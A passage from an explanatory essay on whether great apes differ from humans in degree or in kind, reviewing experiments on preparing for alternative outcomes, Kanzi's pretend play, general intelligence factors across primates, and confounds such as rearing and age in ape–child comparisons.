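A subject might fail for at least two other reasons. It may not understand where the food can go, since chimpanzees and young children sometimes expect food dropped into a slanted tube to fall straight down. Or it may imagine both outcomes but not think of a way to prepare for them. Seed and Dickerson describe an experiment in which a toy mouse could go down either branch of a slide. Only a minority of children aged three to five put mats under both ends to catch it, but the children could say where the mouse would have landed if it had gone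 the other way. Turan-Kucuk and Kibbe (2024) similarly concluded that three-year-olds have more trouble representing possible plans than possible events.

### Can chimpanzees prepare for both outcomes?

*Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes* (Engelmann, Völter and colleagues, 2023) used a task with an easier action. The researchers taught 15 chimpanzees to protect food on two tilting platforms by holding them steady. A human competitor then dropped a stone down a tube. If it landed on a platform the chimpanzee wasn't holding, the platform tipped and the food rolled away towards the competitor. When the tube had one exit, the chimpanzee needed to hold only the platform below it, but when it had an exit above each platform, the stone could hit either.

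The chimpanzees held both platforms on 73% of trials with the forked tube and 49% with the single tube. They showed no sign of improving with practice or of just reacting to having lost food on the previous trial. When they held only one platform, they usually chose the right one with the single tube but did no better than chance with the forked one, so they could predict where the stone would go only when there was one exit.

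Redshaw and Suddendorf weren't convinced. They pointed out that the chimpanzees held both platforms on about half the trials with the single tube, when only one was in danger. On the first trial, seven did so with the single tube and eight with the forked one. They also noted that the chimpanzees wanted both pieces of food, so they might have been thinking "I want this one and that one" rather than "the stone will hit this one or that one". The second exit could have drawn their attention to the second piece of food.

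In *Invited Reply*, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024) accepted that the second exit might have had this effect. But they pointed to an earlier experiment (Engelmann et al., 2021) in which food was already in one of two containers. The chimpanzees stopped searching once they had found it in the first, which they would have had no reason to do if they expected food in both. The team also acknowledged that chimpanzees had not shown this kind of reasoning in a test where one cup was certain to contain a reward and another only might. They proposed that researchers who disagree should design experiments together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean.

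A newer study, *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities* (Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of two rewards by using one piece of food at a time. It tested 21 chimpanzees with an upside-down U-shaped tube. They had practised catching food from a straight tube and had watched food fall from each end of the U-shaped one, but nobody had taught them to use two hands. In their first session, 11 of the 21 covered both ends at least once. Four did so on at least half of their 18 trials, and one did so on all 18.

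Pairs of chimpanzees covered one end each on only 12 of 684 trials, although the researchers had expected them to do better this way. Individuals covered both ends more often when they had a partner and unobstructed access to the tube, perhaps because competition made them try harder. When tested alone again, eight covered both ends on at least half of the trials.

The chimpanzees may have done better than apes in earlier studies because of the apparatus. The ends of the tube were lower and farther apart, and the chimpanzees could hold on to them for support. Several of them consistently used two hands over many trials, much as four-year-olds do, which is strong evidence against the idea that chimpanzees always settle into covering one exit.

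But the chimpanzees may have reached for both ends because food comes out of them, without thinking about where the next piece would go. Warren and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and plan to explore it in further studies. A useful test would be a tube with two visible ends, only one of which can release food. A chimpanzee that understands the possibilities should cover only that end, though the 49% figure from the platform experiment suggests that chimpanzees may use both hands even when they don't need to.

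Even a chimpanzee that passes might not understand that the two possibilities can't both happen. Redshaw and Suddendorf suggest that an animal could represent "maybe left" and "maybe right" separately without connecting them as alternatives. They cite recordings from rodents' brains in which activity in the hippocampus, an area important for memory and navigation, seemed to switch rapidly between possible futures. If chimpanzees do something similar, they can prepare for more than one outcome but may still be unable to reason about how the outcomes are related.

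The forked-tube test also involves a future only a few seconds away. An ape could pass it without being able to imagine tomorrow, or fail it despite being able to imagine a single future event. The test therefore measures one part of nested scenario building, the ability to consider alternatives, and provides little evidence about whether apes can embed those alternatives in a longer plan.

### Kanzi's imaginary juice

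Pretending also requires imagining something that isn't there. A child at a pretend tea party has to keep track of which cup has "tea" while knowing that they are all really empty. Psychologists call this a secondary representation, one of an imagined situation that we keep separate from our representation of the real one.

Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, tested whether Kanzi could keep track of imaginary juice. He was 43 and had learned to communicate with people using symbols. Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* describes the procedure. Kanzi first had to point to whichever of two bottles contained juice, and he was right all 18 times. In the main test, an experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty, transparent cups, then pretended to pour the juice from one cup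 back into the jug. When asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the cup that should still have held the pretend juice on 34 of 50 trials (68%). If he had been guessing, he would have done at least this well less than 1% of the time. He got no reward on these trials and wasn't told whether he was right, so he couldn't learn the answer from them.

To test whether Kanzi thought the pretend juice was real, Bastos and Krupenye gave him a choice between a cup of real juice and an empty cup into which the experimenter had pretended to pour some. He chose the real juice on 14 of 18 trials. In a third experiment, he pointed to the location of a pretend grape 68.9% of the time, so his success wasn't limited to juice.

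The control with real juice is less conclusive than it looks. If Kanzi was sure both cups had juice, he should have chosen them about equally often. But if he only suspected the second cup had some, he would still have preferred the one where he could see it. The psychologist Juan Carlos Gómez raised a related possibility in Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026). Kanzi had learned to point to containers with something in them, so when both cups looked empty, he might have chosen the one the experimenter hadn't tipped out, just in case. This could also explain the result with the grape if the experimenter emptied one of the containers in that test too. A version in which the experimenter moved the pretend juice to a third cup would help test this, because Kanzi would have to follow where the juice went rather than just avoid an emptied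 cup.

It is also hard to generalise from one bonobo with Kanzi's unusual upbringing. Bastos and Krupenye claim only that imagining pretend objects is within the potential of "at least, an enculturated ape". They think, though, that the capacity probably dates back 6 to 9 million years to an ancestor we share with other apes. Kanzi died in March 2025, so researchers can't test him again. According to Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026), Bastos and Krupenye hope to study apes with less human contact and language training.

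Kanzi also followed a pretence that a human had started. The psychologist Paul Harris told Live Science that it would be "a big leap" to compare this with the pretence of two-year-olds, who routinely invent pretend situations of their own, such as drinking from empty cups. Some anecdotes describe apes inventing pretence, including a captive bonobo that seemed to pick blueberries from a photograph and eat them, but the apes might have misunderstood what they were looking at.

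If Kanzi did imagine the juice, Suddendorf could accept the result without giving up his claim about humans. In 2001, he and Andrew Whiten had already reviewed evidence for secondary representation in great apes. To keep track of one imaginary cup of juice, an animal must separate what it imagines from what it sees. Nested scenario building also requires connecting several imagined events, comparing them with alternatives and using the comparison to decide what to do.

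## Can apes and humans be placed on one scale?

Most experiments described so far tested one ability at a time. If the one-scale model is right, whatever makes one species better than another at finding hidden food should also make it better at using tools and understanding other minds. To test this, researchers have to give many different tasks to the same individuals.

### One number for each mind

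The simplest version of the model gives each individual a single number, the general factor, and uses it to predict all of that individual's scores:

*x* = *λg* + *e*

Here *x* is an individual's score on a task and *g* is the individual's general factor. The loading, *λ*, is how strongly the task depends on *g*. It varies from task to task but is the same for everyone who takes the task. The error, *e*, covers everything else that affects the score, such as luck or a knack for that task.

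When we average over many members of a species, most of the errors cancel out. The species' average score is then roughly the loading times its average general factor. Suppose three imaginary species have average general factors of 3, 2 and 1:

| Species | General factor | Memory (loading 10) | Tools (loading 5) | Number (loading 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
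| C | 1 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

The species come in the same order on every task. The gaps are smaller on the number task because it depends less on the general factor, but on each task A leads B by as much as B leads C. So the model predicts the relative sizes of the gaps as well as the order.

Now suppose A scores 10 with tools and B scores 15, while their memory scores stay the same. A would need more of the general factor to explain the memory scores, but B would need more to explain the tool scores. One number for each species can't explain both results, unless having more of the general factor makes a species worse with tools. We would need a second factor, such as skill with the hands. Small samples can reverse the order by chance, so only a reliable reversal counts against the model.

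### Differences within a species and between species

*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews research on humans and other animals. It describes one of the most consistent findings in psychology, that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A single factor typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in their scores. Burkart and colleagues call a factor like this *g* when it applies within a species, and use *G* for one that explains differences between species.

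Finding *g*, a general factor within a species, doesn't establish *G*, a general factor across species. Suppose three members of one species score 6, 7 and 8 with tools and 2, 3 and 4 on memory, in the same order. Three members of another species score 2, 3 and 4 with tools and 6, 7 and 8 on memory. Within each species, individuals who are better with tools also have better memories, so one factor explains all the variation. But the first species is better with tools and the second has a better memory, so we can't rank them on a single scale. A scale that works within one group, whether of mice, people or AI models, may not extend to another.

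Studying *g* also can't reveal an ability that every member of a species has to the same extent. Having two legs doesn't explain why some people run faster than others, because nearly everyone has two. Humans and apes could therefore both have *g* and still differ in kind. If all humans equally had the system for abstract roles that Penn and colleagues proposed, and no ape had it, it could be the most important difference between them without contributing to *g* in either.

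*g* also doesn't have to be a single mechanism. Burkart and colleagues describe a model in which mental processes start out independent and then help one another develop. A child with a good memory might learn words faster, and the words might then help her remember more. Her scores would rise together even though no single ability caused all of them. This is similar to Laland and Seed's view that human abilities reinforce one another as a child grows.

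### Toddlers, apes and monkeys on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the 16 tasks of the Primate Cognition Test Battery to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries or care centres in Africa and Indonesia. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a piece of food as it moved between cups, and six were social, such as copying a demonstration or following someone's gaze.

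The team wanted to compare two explanations of human intelligence. If larger brains had simply made humans better at everything, the children should have a similar lead over the apes on physical and social tasks. The team's alternative, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, was that humans evolved special social skills that let children absorb what their group knows, and that most other human advantages come from this learning. In that case, children too young for school should beat apes on social tasks but not on physical ones.

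Five years later, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 13 long-tailed macaques and five olive baboons. The table shows the percentage of correct responses in both studies. Guessing produces higher scores on some tasks than on others, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Type of task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans | Macaques | Baboons |
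|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 | 54 | 69 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 | 67 | 66 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 | 46 | 46 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 | 53 | 69 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 | 59 | 57 |

Across the three physical categories, the children and chimpanzees both averaged 68% and the orangutans 59%. Across the three social categories, the children averaged 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

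The one-factor model could explain a larger gap on the social tasks if those tasks had higher loadings on the general factor, but it can't explain the whole pattern. The chimpanzees were reliably better than the orangutans on the physical tasks, even when the researchers controlled for age. On the one-factor model, this means that the physical tasks depend on the general factor and chimpanzees have more of it than orangutans. The chimpanzees tied with the children on the same tasks, so they should have as much of the general factor as the children. The two groups should then also tie on the social tasks, but the children scored about twice as high.

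But the contrast is less neat than the averages suggest. Social learning was a single task with three trials, but it makes up a third of the social average. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to about 20. The children did no better than the chimpanzees at pointing to show an experimenter where food was.

The tie on causality depends on a single trial, in which the subject had to use a stick to reach something. Chimpanzees succeeded 74% of the time and children 23%. On the three other causal tasks, such as working out from a rattling sound which cup held a reward, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledged that humans might therefore be distinctive in understanding unobserved causes in general, including other people's mental states, a position close to Povinelli's.

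Which species did better also changed between tasks in the same category, so a single factor can't explain the results. Chimpanzees were reliably better than children at finding food after an experimenter switched the cups around (70% against 57%), but children were reliably better when the food was carried inside a small container and ended up under one of several cups (79% against 64%).

A defender of the one-scale model could reply that the children were still developing, while many of the chimpanzees were adults. Adult humans would presumably beat the chimpanzees on nearly every task in the battery. Those results would fit a single scale more easily, but we wouldn't know how much of the adults' lead came from schooling and language. Researchers also disagree about whether social tasks with a human experimenter are fair to apes.

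### What does the theory-of-mind score measure?

Apes have much larger brains than macaques and baboons, so if brain size determines general intelligence, they should have done better throughout. Chimpanzees reliably beat the macaques on space and causality, but the baboons only on causality. Most of the difference in causality came from the stick task, which none of the monkeys solved. Without that task, the monkeys and apes did not differ reliably.

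On theory of mind, the macaques reliably beat both species of ape, another reversal, since the chimpanzees had beaten the macaques on space. This is weak evidence that macaques understand minds better than chimpanzees do, because the theory-of-mind score came from only two tasks. In one, the experimenter looked up and the subject scored if it looked up too, which macaques did 57% of the time, children 45% and chimpanzees 22%. In the other, the experimenter tried and failed to get a reward out of one of two cups, and the subject then had to choose that cup.

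Schmitt and colleagues point out that an animal can follow a gaze by reflex, or choose a cup because the experimenter's hand was near it. Neither task requires an animal to think about what someone believes, so the score may partly measure how closely an animal watches people.

The similarity between monkeys and apes also has more than one possible explanation. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that apes and monkeys may have similar abilities, and that social intelligence evolved unusually fast in the human line. But they note that the social tasks, which came mainly from research on child development, may have been too hard to show how apes and monkeys differ, and the physical tasks too easy. With only five baboons, the study could also easily have missed a moderate difference.

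The monkeys' results make the tie between chimpanzees and toddlers harder to interpret. The baboons scored within two points of the children on space and within one point on quantities. If the tie shows that chimpanzees and toddlers have equivalent physical cognition, the baboons' scores suggest much the same about baboons.

### General intelligence in other primates

The best evidence for a scale that covers several primate species comes from combining many experiments. Schmitt and colleagues cite a 2006 meta-analysis by Robert Deaner and colleagues, which found that great apes did better overall than other non-human primates. In a later paper, Deaner and others argued that whole-brain size best predicts a species' cognitive ability.

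This supports a general factor among non-human primates, but it doesn't show that humans are on the same scale. Herrmann and colleagues noted that the only such meta-analysis available in 2007 included no humans and no social tasks. Combining studies also creates problems, because laboratories use different methods and have often compared highly trained apes with untrained monkeys.

Amici and colleagues avoided some of these problems by testing all four kinds of great ape and three species of monkey themselves. They found no clear division between apes and monkeys on tasks such as following hidden food and pulling in a reward on an unbroken cloth. On tests of self-control, chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and spider monkeys did better than gorillas, macaques and capuchin monkeys. The four species that did better all have social groups that often split up and re-form. These results don't fit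 a ranking that always puts apes above monkeys.

The evidence for *g* within species is strongest in mice, where *g* usually accounts for 30% to 40% of the variation. Burkart and colleagues report that mice with a higher *g* were also better at reasoning by exclusion, and training their working memory raised their *g*. The factor therefore seems to reflect more than how anxious or active a mouse is.

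Fewer researchers have looked for *g* in primates. One study of 30 rhesus macaques found a factor that accounted for 48% of the variation in scores on six memory and learning tasks. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) also reports a general factor, in 22 cotton-top tamarins given 11 tasks.

Results for chimpanzees conflict. *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities* (2010), by the team behind the test battery, re-analysed the scores of its 106 chimpanzees and 105 children. It found two factors in the chimpanzees, one for spatial tasks and one for a mixture of physical and social tasks, rather than one general factor. The children had three, for spatial, physical and social tasks. This might mean that humans have a separate social ability that chimpanzees lack.

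But the analysis found no *g* in the children either, even though *g* is well established in humans. Burkart and colleagues note that human intelligence tests usually leave out social tasks. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why the children's spatial and physical scores formed separate factors. On some tasks, individuals differed too little to reveal much about how abilities are related. If the battery can't detect *g* in humans, its failure to detect *g* in chimpanzees is only weak evidence that they lack it.

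In 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues did find *g* in 99 chimpanzees, using 13 of the 16 tasks. They estimated that genetic differences accounted for about 53% of the variation in *g*, and the results held up when they retested 86 of the chimpanzees two years later. However, in a further analysis of the same data, the tasks' loadings on *g* ranged from 0.048 to 0.607. When scores are in standard units, the square of a task's loading is the share of its variation that *g* accounts for, so *g* accounted for about 37% of the variation on one task but only 0.2% on another.

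### Testing the same apes again and again

An unreliable test gives an individual different scores on different days for no good reason, and this can hide a connection between two abilities. Psychologists describe the effect with this formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

A reliability of 1 means that a test has no measurement error. If the true correlation between two abilities is 0.6 but both tests have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be only about 0.3. In most studies of apes, researchers test each animal once on each task, so they can't tell whether a low correlation means that two abilities are unrelated or that the tests are unreliable.

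To find out, Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023), in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, tested apes at Leipzig Zoo every two weeks, on 28 occasions. The 43 apes were 24 chimpanzees, eight bonobos, six gorillas and five orangutans. They had five tasks:

- following an experimenter's gaze to the ceiling;
- choosing a cup that rattled because it had food in it;
- choosing the other cup when the one the experimenter shook made no sound;
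- choosing seven pieces of food over five;
- waiting 20 seconds for a larger reward, a task added halfway through the study.

Most of the tasks were fairly reliable, with reliability around 0.75, but it was only about 0.5 for the choice between seven and five pieces. After Bohn and colleagues allowed for measurement error, more than 75% of the variation on each task came from stable differences between individuals. An ape that did well one week tended to do well months later, so apes do seem to have lasting abilities, and their scores don't just reflect how they performed on a particular day.

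Several of the non-social abilities were correlated, as we would expect if apes had a general factor. Gaze following was mostly unrelated to the rest. Bohn and colleagues caution that the shared factor could be attentiveness or motivation rather than an ability to reason. The apes never got a reward for following the experimenter's gaze, so their scores on that task may also depend on how interested they were in people.

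The study gives little support to a ranking of ape species. The scores of the zoo's two chimpanzee groups varied largely independently, so differences between groups were not simply differences between species. The orangutans were the best at choosing the rattling cup and the least likely to follow a gaze. Bohn and colleagues were reluctant to interpret this further reversal because it involved only five orangutans.

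Bohn, Christoph Völter and colleagues followed this up in *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (2026). They gave six tasks to 48 apes from the same four species in 10 sessions over a year and a half, and combined the results with the same apes' scores on other tasks. Stable characteristics of individuals again predicted performance better than temporary conditions or group-level variables. Scores on the non-social tasks correlated substantially with one another, but scores on the social tasks did not correlate with each other or with the non-social scores.

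If this result holds up, an average of several social tasks doesn't measure a single social ability in apes. The 36% that chimpanzees scored in 2007 would combine separate skills, and comparing it with the children's 74% wouldn't measure how far apart the two species are on any one scale. However, a news report on the study, The Brighter Side of News' *Great apes show mental differences that do not follow human rules*, says the reliability of the tasks ranged from very low to acceptable, so some of the social tasks might have been related in ways the study couldn't detect.

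In the same report, every species had both strong and weak performers on every task. Species can overlap in this way and still differ on average, just as some women are taller than most men even though men are taller on average. But when individuals vary this way, an average from five or six animals may depend heavily on which ones live at the zoo. A stronger test of the one-scale model would use several reliable tasks for each ability and give them to many apes and to humans of different ages. Researchers could then check whether the tasks are related in the same way in each species before comparing average scores.

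## Are the comparisons fair to apes?

In the test battery where toddlers scored far higher than chimpanzees on social tasks, the children were Germans living with their families, and the apes came from sanctuaries and care centres. By the age of two and a half, the children had spent thousands of hours with people who pointed at objects, handed them over and demonstrated their use, but most of the apes had not. This difference is a confound, meaning that it could affect the results but isn't the difference the researchers want to study. If experience with people raises scores on these tasks, some of the gap comes from upbringing rather than species.

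### How a test can put apes at a disadvantage

Comparisons between apes and children often have several confounds at once:

| Difference between the groups | How it could lower the apes' scores |
|---|---|
| Children grow up in homes, and captive apes in institutions | The children have had daily practice with gestures such as pointing |
| The experimenter is human and uses human objects | Apes may pay less attention to another species or find the objects strange |
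| Apes sit behind bars or mesh | The barrier may discourage them from interacting with the experimenter |
| Only the children have a parent with them | A nervous ape has nobody to reassure it |
| The apes are much older | Adults may have little interest in a task designed for infants |
| Only the children get spoken instructions | The apes have to work out what the experimenter wants |

These problems are most serious when success depends on understanding a person, as in tests of pointing or imitation. A baboon that chooses between shapes on a screen doesn't have to interpret anyone's behaviour, though it still lacks a child's experience with pictures. Some confounds can favour apes, as when an adult chimpanzee has had many more years than a toddler to learn how objects behave.

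In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) examined nine studies that had compared apes directly with children and reported that the children did better. In all nine, the two groups differed in test setting, test procedure, relevant experience and how researchers recruited them. In eight, the groups' ages didn't overlap. One of these compared one-year-old infants with apes that were 19 years old on average, and included only infants who already pointed.

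Small differences in procedure can greatly affect the results. In one of the nine studies, about half of the infants pointed at a toy less than two metres away without moving closer. The apes saw food six metres away, and they all got as close as they could before gesturing. The researchers concluded that only humans expect others to understand a gesture made from a distance. But when Leavens and other colleagues placed food at roughly the infants' distance from 166 chimpanzees, about half of them signalled from where they were.

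Leavens and colleagues chose the nine studies to represent claims of human superiority, so we can't infer from "nine out of nine" how common these confounds are in the field. A confound also doesn't prove that a result is wrong. Colombo and Scarf point out that some contextual variables are much more plausible explanations than others, and few people would attribute a difference between species to slightly larger pictures. The distance to the food deserves to be taken seriously because changing it produced a different result.

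### Apes that grew up with people

One way to separate the effects of upbringing and species is to test enculturated apes, which have grown up among humans, usually with symbols, human objects and daily interaction. Another of the nine studies included two such apes, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika. As a group, the study's eight apes did worse than its 48 children at using a pointing gesture to find a hidden object. But when Leavens compared only Chantek and Erika with the children, those two did about as well as the children.

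Lyn, Russell and Hopkins (2010), in *The Impact of Environment on the Comprehension of Declarative Communication in Apes*, compared three groups of chimpanzees and bonobos on a similar test. The two groups raised with rich social and linguistic experience scored significantly higher than the group with a standard captive upbringing. Enculturated apes also produce more humanlike gestures. According to *A Cross-Species Study of Gesture and Its Role in Symbolic Development*, adult apes with language training may point with the index finger, rather than just reach, more often than human infants under 19 months.

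Kanzi, the bonobo that later took part in the pretend-juice experiment, had an unusual upbringing. As an infant he was present while researchers tried to teach symbols to his adoptive mother, Matata, and he began using the symbols even though they weren't teaching him. In 1993 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues reported that he responded correctly to spoken requests about as often as a two-year-old girl. He was about eight when tested, so the age difference favoured him.

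Upbringing also matters for apes not raised in human homes. *Emotional engagements predict and enhance social cognition in young chimpanzees* reports significant differences between two groups of nursery-raised chimpanzees in cooperation and in joint attention (attending to the same thing as someone else). If two nurseries can produce different results, a single group of captive chimpanzees is a poor guide to the species. *The Role of Socio-Communicative Rearing Environments* (Russell, Lyn and Schaeffer, 2011) criticised the 2007 comparison with toddlers for failing to control for rearing.

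### What does a human upbringing change?

An ape that grows up with people might develop an understanding of them that it would otherwise lack. Or it might have that understanding anyway and only learn to pay attention to humans. It might also have had practice at the test, since people who raise apes often point at food.

Researchers who doubt that upbringing explains the gap emphasise that children need no special training. *Bonobos and chimpanzees exploit helpful but not prohibitive gestures* (MacLean and Hare, 2015) describes a comparison of human, bonobo and chimpanzee infants in which only the humans showed spontaneous skill at reading human gestures. But Leavens and colleagues note that human infants take about nine months to follow a point to something nearby, and almost twice as long to follow one to something behind them. An ape that sees people point for a few minutes in an experiment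 has not had comparable experience.

If attention is the main obstacle, though, ordinary apes should succeed once the experimenter gets them to look. Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, tested this with nine sanctuary chimpanzees. Each chimpanzee had a key that could open only one of two boxes, and one box contained tools the chimpanzee needed to get grapes. The experimenter sat midway between the boxes and pointed with an arm across the body, so the hand was not right beside the correct box.

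| What the experimenter did | Correct choices (50% expected by chance) |
|---|---|
| Looked and pointed, called the chimpanzee's name and made food grunts | 73% |
| Looked and pointed silently | 53% |
| Looked and made food grunts, without pointing | 46% |

Human infants in similar tests score about 64% at 14 months and 77% at 18 months. These chimpanzees weren't enculturated, so they didn't need a human home to learn to use pointing as a cue. The attention explanation would also fit enculturated apes because, according to *Learning from communication versus observation in great apes*, they pay much more attention to humans than mother-reared apes do.

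The experiment doesn't show that the chimpanzees understood that the person wanted to help. A chimpanzee could hear its name, look up and go the way the arm was pointing without considering why anyone would point. We also can't tell whether the name or the grunts made the difference, because the experimenter always used them together.

Other evidence makes the effect of upbringing less certain. Melis and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hopkins and others that found no effect of rearing on how 138 chimpanzees performed in a pointing task. Most of those chimpanzees had taken part in many earlier experiments, which might have taught them to attend to people regardless of how they grew up.

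If any upbringing enables apes to understand a gesture as children do, then apes have the mechanisms to learn it. Humans would still learn it much more readily, but that would be a difference in degree. However, when an ape sees a gesture and chooses the correct one of two boxes, that doesn't establish that it understands the gesture as a child does.

### Do apes raised like children become like children?

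In 2007 Christophe Boesch, who had studied wild chimpanzees for decades, criticised psychologists for comparing captive apes with humans who had grown up in normal conditions for their species. He thought differences in living conditions could produce the differences in thinking that researchers attributed to evolution. Tomasello and Call replied that apes raised like children in human homes still do not become like children, which suggests that a poor environment does not explain the whole gap.

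Speech best supports their reply. Several people have raised apes at home, where the apes heard much the same language as a child does, but none learned to talk. Even Leavens and colleagues accept this as a true species difference. But the difference may have more to do with control of the voice than with thinking, since other primates show little ability to learn new sounds.

The evidence on sharing attention is more disputed. From about age one, human infants hold up objects to show people and point at things that interest them, even when they don't want anything. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* (Tomasello, 2022) describes a study in which Tomasello and Malinda Carpenter looked for this behaviour in three young chimpanzees raised by humans. They never saw it, either in long observations or in situations designed to encourage it.

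Leavens and colleagues reply that every enculturated ape points, and they list apes that did so to give information. Gua, a home-raised chimpanzee, pointed to her nose when someone asked where it was, and Matata sometimes pointed towards distant noises while walking in the woods.

The two sides are partly counting different behaviors. Gua was answering a question, whereas the infants start the exchange themselves. Matata's pointing is a better counterexample, and a few reports describe similar gestures by wild apes. If these reports are right, apes can direct attention without asking for anything, but they do it far less often than children. Apes and children may then differ in how much they want to share their interest. Tomasello's observations of three chimpanzees suggest that growing up with humans isn't enough to create that desire, although three animals are too few to establish what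 every ape would do.

Boesch's criticism still applies to how apes behave with other apes. An ape raised in a human home gains experience with people but may lack the ape company in which its social skills would normally develop. No one has worked out how much each influence contributes, and Boesch (2020) notes that the data needed to measure ecology's effect on cognitive abilities are still missing.

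### Standards that humans don't meet

Anthropocentric bias is the tendency to judge other minds by tests, settings or standards fitted to humans. It can lead researchers to deny that animals have an ability because the animals don't show it as humans do. The experiment in which people called chimpanzees by name suggests that a chimpanzee that ignores a silent person's pointing may just not be paying attention, even if it seems unable to understand the gesture.

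A subtler mistake is to compare animals with an idealised picture of human thinking. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation". If we assume that humans always reason from abstract principles, an animal that uses a simpler method will seem fundamentally different, even when people use that method too. We have already seen humans fall short of this ideal. Many college students struggled with a same–different test, for example, and most people can't follow deeply nested sentences.

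In one of the nine studies Leavens and colleagues discuss, the researchers argued that subjects who really understood visual attention would ignore a certain difference in where someone was looking. Three-year-olds ignored it and chimpanzees didn't, so the researchers concluded that chimpanzees understood less. Another team later found that human adults respond like the chimpanzees, so the same reasoning would imply that adults don't really understand visual attention either.

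They also object to Carpenter and Call's demand for unequivocal evidence that an ape's "sole (and spontaneous) goal" in gesturing was to share its interest. Nobody could provide that evidence for a one-year-old child, who can't explain why she is pointing. Researchers who give the child the benefit of the doubt should do the same for the ape, or explain what other evidence justifies treating them differently.

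Leavens and colleagues go further and argue that no behaviour can establish which mental state caused it, because we can't measure the mental state independently. They compare explaining a gesture by a wish to share attention with explaining it by demonic possession. I think this goes too far. Scientists often infer causes they can't measure directly, and can support an inference by testing predictions that rival explanations don't make. In the barrier test with King Kong, researchers did this by giving two groups of apes different experiences and then showing them the same film.

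The results of a comparison also depend on which humans are tested. Leavens and Bard (2011), in *Environmental influences on joint attention in great apes*, point out that people in different cultures pass false-belief tests at substantially different ages. An ability can be unique to humans without being universal among them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of exact number concepts, which depend on cultural tools such as number words. A chimpanzee may lack those concepts because it lacks the culture, rather than because it is unable to learn them.

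### Results that flatter apes

Weak methods can also make apes look more capable than they are. Many researchers test only a few animals and emphasize the best performer. If 20 apes guess on a test that each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one will pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. One exceptional ape can show what its species is capable of, but only if it keeps succeeding when retested. The orangutan that did so well with four cups did not repeat her success in the follow-up experiment.

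The new pointing experiment has this weakness too. Three of the nine chimpanzees did reliably better than chance, and three are very unlikely to have done that well by luck. But Melis and colleagues say that six beat chance, using a more lenient standard of at least nine correct choices out of 12. A chimpanzee that guessed every time would meet that standard about 7% of the time (in 299 of the 4,096 possible sequences of right and wrong choices), which is above the usual 5% cutoff.

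Apes that take part in many studies may also learn how experiments work. When Bohn and colleagues repeatedly tested apes on finding food by exclusion, the apes performed at chance for most of the first 14 rounds and then slowly improved. Someone who tested them only at the end might have concluded that apes in general have an ability that these apes had acquired through practice. Repeated testing can also lower apes' scores. The apes followed the experimenter's gaze less often once they had learned that it never led to anything interesting.

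Researchers can hardly avoid testing experienced animals because so few apes are available. All nine chimpanzees in the pointing experiment already knew the apparatus, and four had been in an earlier pointing study. Separate studies also draw on the same small populations, as in the research on false beliefs. The chimpanzees in the pointing experiment lived at Ngamba Island, as did those in the experiments on conflicting evidence.

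Loose procedures can produce false successes too. Hopkins, Russell and colleagues (2013), in *Are Chimpanzees Really So Poor at Understanding Imperative Pointing?*, found that chimpanzees rivalled pet dogs at following a request made by pointing. The chimpanzees had to pass an object through the tube the experimenter pointed at. But according to *Prelinguistic human infants and great apes show different communicative strategies*, the experimenter's hand was only 5 to 10 centimetres from the correct tube, so the chimpanzees could have chosen whichever tube was nearest the hand.

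Bohn and colleagues point out that researchers rarely check whether results with apes hold up. When they tested the same apes repeatedly, average scores on most tasks led to the same conclusions each time, which is fairly reassuring. But the results might not carry over to a different group of apes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that tolerance of others varies more between groups of chimpanzees than some researchers had supposed it did between species.

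### Testing children and apes at the same age

In *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (2014), Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues removed several of the usual confounds. They gave nine social and five physical tasks to 48 children and 49 chimpanzees and bonobos, all roughly two to four years old. Every subject had a familiar caregiver in the room or nearby. The children and apes did not differ reliably on three further tests of attention and motivation, one of which measured how long they kept trying to open a locked box.

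On the physical tasks, the two-year-old children and apes did about equally well, but the children were ahead at three and further ahead at four. The tie between toddlers and chimpanzees in the 2007 battery therefore depended partly on the children's age. On the social tasks, the children were ahead at every age, and their lead grew. Wobber and colleagues also followed 44 young apes through three years of tests. The apes' scores rose by an average of 9.2% on the physical tasks and 6.1% on the social ones, while the children's scores rose by over 30% on both between the ages of two and four.

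Children and apes differed especially clearly on two tasks. One was to copy how an experimenter had obtained a reward, and the other was to join two pipes after watching the experimenter try and fail. Children succeeded by age three, but fewer than half of the apes did, even at age eight.

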